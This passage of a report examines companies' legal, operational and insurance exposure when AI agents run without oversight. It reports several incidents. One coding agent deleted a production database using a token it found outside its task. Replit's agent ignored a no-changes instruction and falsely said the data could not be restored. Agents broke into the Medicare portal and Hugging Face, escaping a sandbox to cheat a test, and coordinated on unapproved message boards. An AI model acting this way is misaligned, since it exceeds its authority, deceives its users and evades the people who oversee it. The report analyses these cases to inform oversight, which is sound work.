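| California privacy law | Failing to give notice of a covered hiring tool | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional | Depends on the number of violations |

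Under the European and British laws, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, except that the AI Act applies the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The AI Act's heaviest fine, €35 million or 7% of turnover, is for prohibited practices. No authority can fine the retailer over the high-risk duties before December 2027, but the Act's transparency duties, which also carry the 3% maximum, already apply to its refund agent.

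Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. Authorities setting a GDPR fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, how many people it affected, and the technical and organisational measures the company had taken. The AI Act lists similar factors. An oversight structure can therefore reduce a fine, even when it failed to prevent the breach. It can also shorten the breach and limit the number of people affected, for example when a reviewer spots a pattern of bad rejections after a week.

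Regulators can fine a company under the GDPR even if its management didn't know of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority must show intent or negligence, but that it is enough if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. *Agentic AI*, a guide to UK and EU compliance by the law firm Kennedys, recommends documenting how people supervise an agent, because regulators will probably want evidence that people set its limits.

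Under American federal law, the FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice and instead seeks an order. Breaking that order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. If the order required the company to monitor its AI agents, it could be penalized directly for lacking an oversight structure.

### Contracts the agent makes

An agent that places orders or agrees to terms can bind its owner. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. If a retailer gave an agent access to its suppliers' ordering pages and the agent bought 5,000 kettles instead of 500, the retailer would probably have to pay for all 5,000.

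The retailer's best hope would be to show that the supplier knew the order was a mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two computer programs had made on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine had reversed the trades. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program that profited, since the programs couldn't know anything. It found no sign that he had set the price to exploit a mistake, and held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

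A company that notices a bad trade afterwards may have no right to undo it. Safeguards such as a spending limit or an approval step have to apply before the agent commits. The company could also tell suppliers in advance that orders above a certain value need a named buyer's confirmation, which would make it harder for them to claim that the agent had authority.

### Negligence

To win in negligence, a claimant usually has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused her a foreseeable loss. Absent oversight bears most directly on the standard of care. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a company is careless if

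B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. English courts weigh the same considerations without the formula.

Suppose the refund agent can email customers, and on one day in 500 it sends bank details to the wrong people, costing customers £50,000. The expected loss is £100 a day. If 50 emails a day contain bank details and an employee spends three minutes checking each, the checks cost about £38 a day in wages at £15 an hour. On these invented figures, the retailer would be careless not to check. If the employee had to read all 1,000 emails, the cost would be £750 a day and the formula would no longer require it. Negligence law can therefore favour checking a few risky actions over approving everything.

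Foreseeability is becoming harder to dispute. Hawthorne (2026) points out in a legal commentary that leaders of prominent AI companies have said publicly that even sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that third parties may be harmed. A claimant can cite those statements against a deployer that took no precautions.

Negligence law still has gaps because courts in Britain and many American states are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between parties with no special relationship. Moffatt did recover, because he had relied on information the airline gave him. A wrongly rejected job applicant would usually do better under discrimination or data protection law.

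### Consumer law

Consumer law often makes the claimant's case easier, because a trader can break it without being careless. If the refund agent tells customers that they can't return a cracked kettle, the statement is misleading even if the retailer tried hard to prevent it. Oversight mainly affects how long the false statements continue. In Britain, it can also provide a defence to some criminal consumer charges if the trader can show that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A retailer without records of any checks would struggle to prove that.

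A company also faces legal risk from what it advertises about its agent. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold an "AI lawyer", of deceiving consumers about what the product could do, and the company paid $193,000. Brinsa notes that Ferguson supported that case but dissented the same day from one against Rytr, whose AI writing service could be used to write fake reviews. He didn't think a company should be liable merely because customers might misuse its tool. Under his approach, a retailer could face more risk from falsely promising human review than from the agent itself.

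### Who accesses a website

Agents also act on other companies' computers, and may be trespassing when they do. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a criminal law against hacking that also allows civil claims. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a civil claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

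In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity chose not to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. A district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted that ban.

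The result depended on how the software works, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains. Comet runs on the user's own computer:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to buy.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser communicates with Amazon.

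Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court was also wary of Amazon's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) because the CFAA is a criminal law, and under that reading ordinary shoppers could have faced charges for using an AI assistant.

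The court confined its ruling to access under the CFAA and a similar California law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they weren't creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open tort claims, and Amazon can still use its terms of service. The ruling was also preliminary, deciding only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a ban while the case continues. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The request failed, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the August ruling remained in place on 10 September.

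The ruling helps vendors more than deployers. If the user is the one who accesses a site, a company whose staff send an agent to collect a rival's prices may be the liable party. The company would have a defence if it hadn't acted intentionally, but that defence weakens once the rival has complained in writing. The position could change for agents that run on the vendor's own servers, since the vendor's computers would then contact the site directly. A deployer therefore needs a record of where its agent runs, whose login it uses and which sites staff may send it to. Without one, it can't easily show who started a disputed visit.

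### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The CFAA fits poorly when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, because most of its provisions require a person to have acted intentionally or knowingly. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close that gap. Under MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a news report on the proposal, it would treat the two main parties as follows:

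- **Operators** would be liable under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

An oversight structure would matter more under this bill than under the current CFAA. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. Software can't know about a risk, so a court would have to decide whose recklessness counts. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley described users as liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, permission limits and a tested stop procedure would be good evidence for the operator, while a log full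 of unread warnings would count against it.

The bill is still only a proposal, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the senators would have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. President Trump has opposed new limits on AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, the bill would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also thinks divided government makes the timing of any AI law uncertain.

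This bill is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes. Warner introduced that act in July, and its full title concerns access, gatekeepers and non-discriminatory transfer.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. She can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data files. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so she couldn't use it to claim for an unpaid refund or an unfair job rejection.

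The retailer would usually be a customer of the software company, but it becomes a manufacturer if it sells software under its own name. Suppose it sells an own-brand heating app whose agent turns on a fan heater in an empty house and starts a fire. The family could sue the retailer as the manufacturer, arguing that the app was defective because it turned on heaters without asking anyone, which is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

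The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect complex software. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, a claimant might use a breach of Article 14 of the AI Act to establish this second presumption, although the courts would have to decide whether human oversight counts as such a requirement for the damage in question. A manufacturer that kept no logs has little evidence to disclose or to use in rebutting a presumption. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability in their contracts with buyers.

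American courts are moving in the same direction, but less evenly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over an AI chatbot proceed without deciding whether the company was liable. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

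### Directors who set up no oversight

Directors can breach their duties by failing to oversee the company. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the leading case on this is *Caremark* (1996). Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf if the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or set one up and then consciously ignored its warnings. Shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly, and these claims usually fail.

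In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed shareholders to proceed with a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. The company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although it was essential to a company that made only ice cream. Boeing's directors later settled a similar case over aircraft safety for $237.5 million. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge confirmed that senior officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

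An agent that answers refund requests is less central to a retailer than listeria testing is to an ice cream maker like Blue Bell. A brokerage whose agents place trades is closer to Blue Bell's situation, and a shareholder could ask why nobody reported the agents' errors to the board. The directors would have a much stronger defense if they had received regular reports, even poor ones, because courts are far more likely to hold directors liable for making no attempt at oversight than for overseeing badly.

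British directors owe the company reasonable care, skill and diligence. After Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 under enormous losses that one trader had hidden, the courts disqualified several directors who had failed to supervise him or to understand the business well enough to do so. The judge held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it. There is little reason to expect a judge to be more forgiving of directors who delegate work to software.

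### How supplier contracts move the risk

Legislators are considering putting more responsibility on the companies that build agents, but those companies can use contracts to shift it to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers has updated its Commercial Terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake. Vendors of every size use similar language, so the phrase alone doesn't identify the provider.

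The *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) from the software company Sanity makes the customer "solely responsible for all decisions, actions, and omissions taken in reliance on AI outputs". This wording fits a person who follows an AI recommendation, but it fits an agent less well, because nobody relies on the agent's output when it issues a refund directly. A customer could therefore argue that the clause doesn't cover the refund. Even then, the customer would have little to claim for, because Sanity supplies its AI "as is", without warranties.

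Anthropic's consumer terms more explicitly make users responsible for all "Actions", including those they direct Claude to take. The company's terms for schools make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI's original terms for its Business Hub, which gives companies data about how they appear in ChatGPT, went further and appeared to make companies give up a wide range of legal claims. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed this release of claims on 18 November to cover those arising from a business's own agent.

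Some suppliers also require oversight. Anthropic's updated usage policy, which took effect on 12 November, requires human oversight of high-impact decisions affecting people's rights and wellbeing, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the reviewer must have the authority to change Claude's recommendations. If the retailer's hiring agent runs on Claude and rejects applicants alone, the retailer could be in breach of its supplier's terms as well as the GDPR. It might then lose the service, or a right to compensation from the vendor, when it needed help defending a claim.

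Customers with enough bargaining power can change these terms. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) suggests several provisions, which would look like this for the refund agent:

- **An authorised action profile**, listing the systems it may use, the actions it may take alone, those that need approval and those it must never take. It might pay up to £100 alone, wait for approval above that, and never change a customer's bank details.
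- **Oversight thresholds for each task**, ranging from no prior approval, through checking a sample afterwards or supervising with a power to override, to approval before every action.
- **Technical limits**, such as a maximum daily total, a cap on the speed of payments and a way to reverse them.
- **Records** detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did and whether it stayed within its profile.
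- **Liability terms** confirming that an action outside the profile is a breach of contract, and who pays for the resulting harm.

The liability terms depend on the rest of the contract. If the contract never defines what the agent may do, the retailer can't show that an action was unauthorised, and the vendor can say the software worked as designed. Most small customers have to accept standard terms, so they need to limit what the agent can do through the product's settings or their own payment system. If English law governs the contract, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may prevent a vendor from relying on an unreasonable exclusion of liability in its standard terms.

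A contract between the retailer and its vendor doesn't bind the applicant or the customer. The applicant can still sue the retailer, which then has to recover the money from the vendor. An indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay, and it may not cover regulatory fines.

### Which laws have produced penalties

Regulators and courts have already penalised companies and professionals for leaving people out, or for giving them only a nominal role, in cases about earlier kinds of software:

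- **Automated trading.** In 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Before trading began, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for inadequate risk controls and supervision.
- **Managing workers.** In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company, €2.6 million. Among other failings, it hadn't given riders a way to obtain human intervention or contest decisions when its algorithms excluded them from work.
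- **Dismissals.** In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had made solely automated decisions to deactivate some drivers, because it hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. A Dutch court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give drivers the information they were owed.
- **Court filings.** In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they filed cases that ChatGPT had invented, and then stood by them.

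None of these penalties concerned an AI agent, so a claimant would have to argue by analogy. The Uber case is a close analogy for the retailer's hiring agent, which also makes decisions about people's work, and the law behind that case applies now. The Knight Capital case is a good guide for a brokerage, but less so for a shop, which has no equivalent duty to supervise its software.

The newer, more specific laws have a thinner record:

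| Law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR and financial supervision rules | Have produced fines over automated systems |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Has produced a small award over a chatbot, in *Moffatt* |
| *Caremark* duties | Have produced large settlements in other industries |
| AB 316 | In force, but removes a defence and carries no penalty of its own |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
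| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Can't produce fines until December 2027 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed |

Pending cases may fill some of the gaps. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws over its agents' conduct. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. These cases concern a developer whose agents escaped its control, and a judgment against OpenAI wouldn't necessarily apply to a retailer that bought a finished product. The cases could still influence what courts consider reasonable precautions for anyone running an agent.

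## Operational exposure without an oversight structure

A company can lose data or a weekend's work to an agent even if nobody sues. The size of the loss depends on the agent's mistake, how soon somebody notices, and whether they can stop the agent and undo what it did. It helps to ask the same five questions about each incident: what authority the agent had, what it did, who noticed and when, what was lost, and which missing safeguard would have prevented or shortened the incident.

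### PocketOS and the deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent tried to fix a problem with its login details by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

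To do that it needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it. A single request deleted everything in nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

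Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X. But the newest backup he could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning drivers came to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he wrote his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

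PocketOS got its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that he and Cooper both said it took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps extra backups at another site in case a data centre fails. The agent's request had gone through an old route that also made the backups look unavailable. The lasting harm was a weekend of emergency work for PocketOS and its customers, much of it probably caused by the wait for someone at Railway who knew about the other backups and could restore them.

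Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes the reply at length. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats the reply as a confession, but it is weak evidence because a language model asked to explain an action produces a plausible explanation that may not give the real cause. The record of requests is much better evidence and shows what the agent did and which token it used.

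Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that the set-up pages didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS held a token more powerful than anyone there realised, and an inventory of what its agent could reach might have revealed this. PocketOS controlled only some of the arrangements that could have changed the outcome.

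| Arrangement | Who could have set it up | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the token out of files the agent could read | PocketOS | The agent could not have used it |
| A token that could manage domains and nothing else | PocketOS, if Railway had offered one | Railway's system would have refused the request |
| Approval of each command in Cursor | PocketOS | Uncertain |
| A delay before a deletion takes effect | Railway | Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself |
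| A recent backup with another company | PocketOS | Crane could have restored most bookings without waiting for Railway |

It is uncertain whether anyone approved the request. It identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it held live data, so a developer who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. Crane also doesn't say whether his team had set Cursor to auto-approve commands.

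The delay is the most instructive row. Railway already held deletions for 48 hours when a customer made them in its dashboard, but not when software sent the same instruction directly. Whether the deletion could be reversed therefore depended on how the agent sent it. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now applies to both routes. The retailer should check whether its refund agent can bypass a similar delay. Staff may be able to cancel a payment from their screen for an hour after making it, while a payment that the agent sends directly to the bank goes through at once.

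Railway's built-in agent is supposed to avoid the problem, since Abdelwahab says it holds all destructive changes for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, an unverified post on Railway's help forum, johanstivenrengifo complains that this agent deleted a database and its disk when asked only to analyse a connection error. Both accounts could be true if the customer approved the change without seeing what it contained.

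Watching the agent would not have saved PocketOS, because nobody can read a request, understand it and press stop within nine seconds. Even when the damage takes longer, a person can react too late to prevent much of it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation against Claude Code. At that rate, a person who reacted after half a minute would already have lost about 14,000 files.

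A well-known earlier case occurred in July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Models and products have changed a lot since then, so the case is weak evidence about today's agents, but its main feature recurred at PocketOS, where the agent's access allowed an action that written instructions forbade.

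### The Medicare portal and the cost of delay

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get unpublished data from another Australian health body and failed. It then got past the restrictions on the Medicare site, which Services Australia runs, read internal files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI had asked it for research and hadn't authorised any of this.

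The site held totals, not individual medical records. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence of access to patients' records. The immediate burden was therefore mostly staff time, including overnight work by security analysts and a review across several agencies. The delay is more serious, and it can be measured from the documents.

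| Australian time, 2026 | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw in the site | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
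| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

Nobody noticed the break-in to the Medicare portal for 54 days. Services Australia's systems did not detect it, and OpenAI found it only by searching back through what it described as billions of test and training runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI began this search partly because of a separate breach at Hugging Face in July. Without that breach, the Medicare case might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI had at least kept the records that made the search possible.

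OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australians. It may have needed some of that time to work out which runs had reached real systems. But its agent had found a flaw that let a stranger give instructions to a government server, and the server's owner didn't know about the flaw. Anyone else could have found it during those weeks. A short warning in August, with the full findings to follow, would have let Services Australia start repairs a month earlier.

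OpenAI sent the notice to an address for security reports from the public, which staff check only once a day. They opened it on a Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived, and began to validate the flaw on Monday. Companies that don't use agents can have this problem too, since another company's agent may break into their systems. The retailer needs an address for such reports that somebody reads at weekends, and a named person who can act on them.

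Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Kwon said this let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. This is OpenAI's own account, given to a parliamentary committee while it was apologising, but it suggests that much of the 83 days was avoidable.

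No general rule set a deadline for that warning. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Several news reports said in November that Australia would make immediate reporting compulsory. The official recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted it in full, which commits it to considering a deadline.

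Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. A retailer that doesn't monitor its agent may discover a breach very late, and by then many more customers may be affected.

Late detection does the most damage when losses build up over time. Suppose a supplier changes its product codes and the refund agent starts wrongly refunding 30 customers a day at £35 each, so the retailer loses £1,050 a day. If an employee checks a sample of refunds every week, the loss stops at about £7,350. If nobody looks for 54 days, it reaches £56,700. Faster detection would not have helped PocketOS, whose loss was complete in nine seconds, so that kind of action needs a safeguard that applies before it happens.

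### Break-ins during developers' own tests

The Hugging Face breach began in a test of whether OpenAI's models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the models used a flaw to leave their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and entered Hugging Face's internal systems to cheat on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved.

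Other developers then found similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Meta also reported that an agent had hacked a company after receiving internet access by mistake.

| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases |
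|---|---|---|
| What authority did the agents have? | To attack targets inside a sandbox | To attack test targets; a mistake in the set-up also gave them internet access |
| What did they do? | Left the sandbox and reached some internal datasets and several service credentials | Broke into three real organisations; one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
| Who noticed, and when? | Hugging Face disclosed the attack of 11–13 July on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July; the tests went back to April |
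| What did it cost? | An investigation at Hugging Face, and later a pause in some of OpenAI's training | Clean-up at the organisations affected, and a pause in Anthropic's training |
| What was missing? | A sandbox that held, and live monitoring | A check on network access before the tests, and live monitoring |

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages, according to Paubox, a secure email vendor. The fullest public accounts come from OpenAI and the reviewers it invited. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Fortune also describes OpenAI agents that used a German wiki as a message board. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent posted a workaround for the others. In both cases, outsiders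 saw the agents' activity before OpenAI publicly mentioned it.

Anthropic has since built a tool that scans a model's actions during tests and blocks apparent attempts to escape. Its head of safeguards told the Australian committee that the company also searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face breach and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

These cases are poor evidence of how often ordinary deployments fail. A letter to OpenAI from several American states, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026), quotes the company's description of tests that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation". A shop's refund agent has no such instruction. Developers also test unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards turned off, and run them far more often than any shop would. According to an expert comment collected by Scimex, an Australian science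 news service, an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change. Such differences can also make a shop's agent riskier, since it may hold real customer records and a working payment account, which a test agent normally lacks.

The Medicare case is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending, not to carry out an attack, and the agent treated a refusal as an obstacle. A deployer could give an agent a similar task, such as collecting competitors' prices. The deployer would probably use a released model with more safeguards, so the case shows a kind of failure to look for but not how likely it is.

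### How common missing oversight is

These incidents are not enough to estimate how many organisations are unprepared, and reliable figures are scarce. A survey would need to ask companies that use agents whether they keep a list of them, whether each agent has a named owner, what limits apply to its access, and whether anyone has tested the procedure for stopping it. It would also need a sample that wasn't drawn from a software vendor's customers.

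One widely quoted figure is older and covers AI in general. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group, or roughly 76 of 78 organisations, lacked proper access controls for AI. The report gives no matching figure for organisations that had no breach, so it is unclear whether the controls help. IBM also sells security and AI governance software, so it benefits from a large number. I would use the figure only as evidence that many breached companies have weak controls.

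The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the sponsor does. A company with a policy document but no way to stop its agents can truthfully say that it has "AI governance". It would have a harder time giving a reassuring answer if asked who can stop its refund agent at 3 a.m. and when they last tried.

Usage data avoids that problem because it doesn't rely on people's descriptions of their own controls. Anthropic used such data to find that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. The finding covers only the absence of one control in one product, though, and some of those users may have worked in a sandbox where a mistake could do little harm.

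In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop in Valencia with 30 specialists from universities, industry and government. They argue that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the trouble happened several steps earlier, and that another company may control the logs the supervisor needs. PocketOS had a similar problem because only Railway could see that the backups still existed. They also warn that software documentation easily goes out of date, even without AI, and this applies to any inventory of agents. The specialists' views suggest where gaps are likely, but the workshop didn't measure how many firms have these problems.

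The number of exposed firms is probably growing, even if the share with poor oversight stays the same, because the share of large firms scaling agents grew by nearly half in a year, according to McKinsey.

### Why incident counts don't give a failure rate

Public databases collect cases like PocketOS, but calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of actions that agents took, which nobody publishes. If reported incidents doubled next year, the cause could be less reliable agents, companies using twice as many of them, or more victims reporting what happened.

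The incident entries need careful reading. A press report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a software-generated summary, records significant data loss, although Railway had restored the data by the date of the entry.

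Dramatic failures are also more likely to become public. Tom's Hardware covered one in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. If an agent orders printer paper twice a week for three months, that isn't much of a news story, and the company may never tell anyone. Crane published his account because he was angry and wanted help, but another founder might have kept quiet to avoid losing customers.

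OpenAI's search through billions of runs comes closest to supplying a total. It is tempting to divide the few known break-ins by billions and conclude that such behaviour is vanishingly rare. If a search finds k cases in n runs and catches a share d of the real ones, the estimated rate is

k ÷ (n × d).

OpenAI has not published a full count of cases or an estimate of the share it missed. Most of those runs may also have had no internet access. If so, they could not have ended in a break-in and don't belong in the total.

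An organisation can do better with its own agents, because it has both numbers. Suppose the retailer checks 3,000 randomly chosen refund decisions and finds no serious mistake. By a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number checked gives an upper limit on the rate of serious mistakes at 95% confidence, here one in 1,000. At 1,000 refunds a day, the agent could still be making about one serious mistake a day. The estimate also covers only mistakes a reviewer can recognise, and the retailer would have to start the count again after giving the agent a new tool or replacing its model.

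## Reputational and insurance exposure without an oversight structure

Most of the refund agent's mistakes would be known only to the retailer and one customer. When one becomes public, the retailer's reputation depends partly on whether it can explain who was in charge. Insurance may not cover the damage, because in 2026 some insurers began excluding AI from ordinary liability policies.

### How a mistake becomes a loss of trust

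Suppose a shop's AI agent wrongly refuses a refund for a cracked kettle. If the customer reaches an employee who can see the reason for the refusal and pay her that day, she has lost ten minutes. If the employee says that the system decided and he can't change it, she learns that nobody at the shop controls the software handling her money. His answer reveals a lack of oversight, and the shop could have the same problem after a correct refusal if nobody could explain it.

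In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD couldn't get its chatbot to find his parcel or connect him to a person. He prompted it to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was, and his screenshots spread widely. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. The lack of a way to reach a person helped turn a routine lost parcel into international news.

*AI Safety for Business*, an opinion article in IBTimes Australia by the co-founder of an AI company, argues that a business should be able to answer "who decided?" before it launches a system. It suggests having an employee pose as a frustrated customer and timing how long the system takes to hand the conversation to a person. The retailer could run that test in an afternoon.

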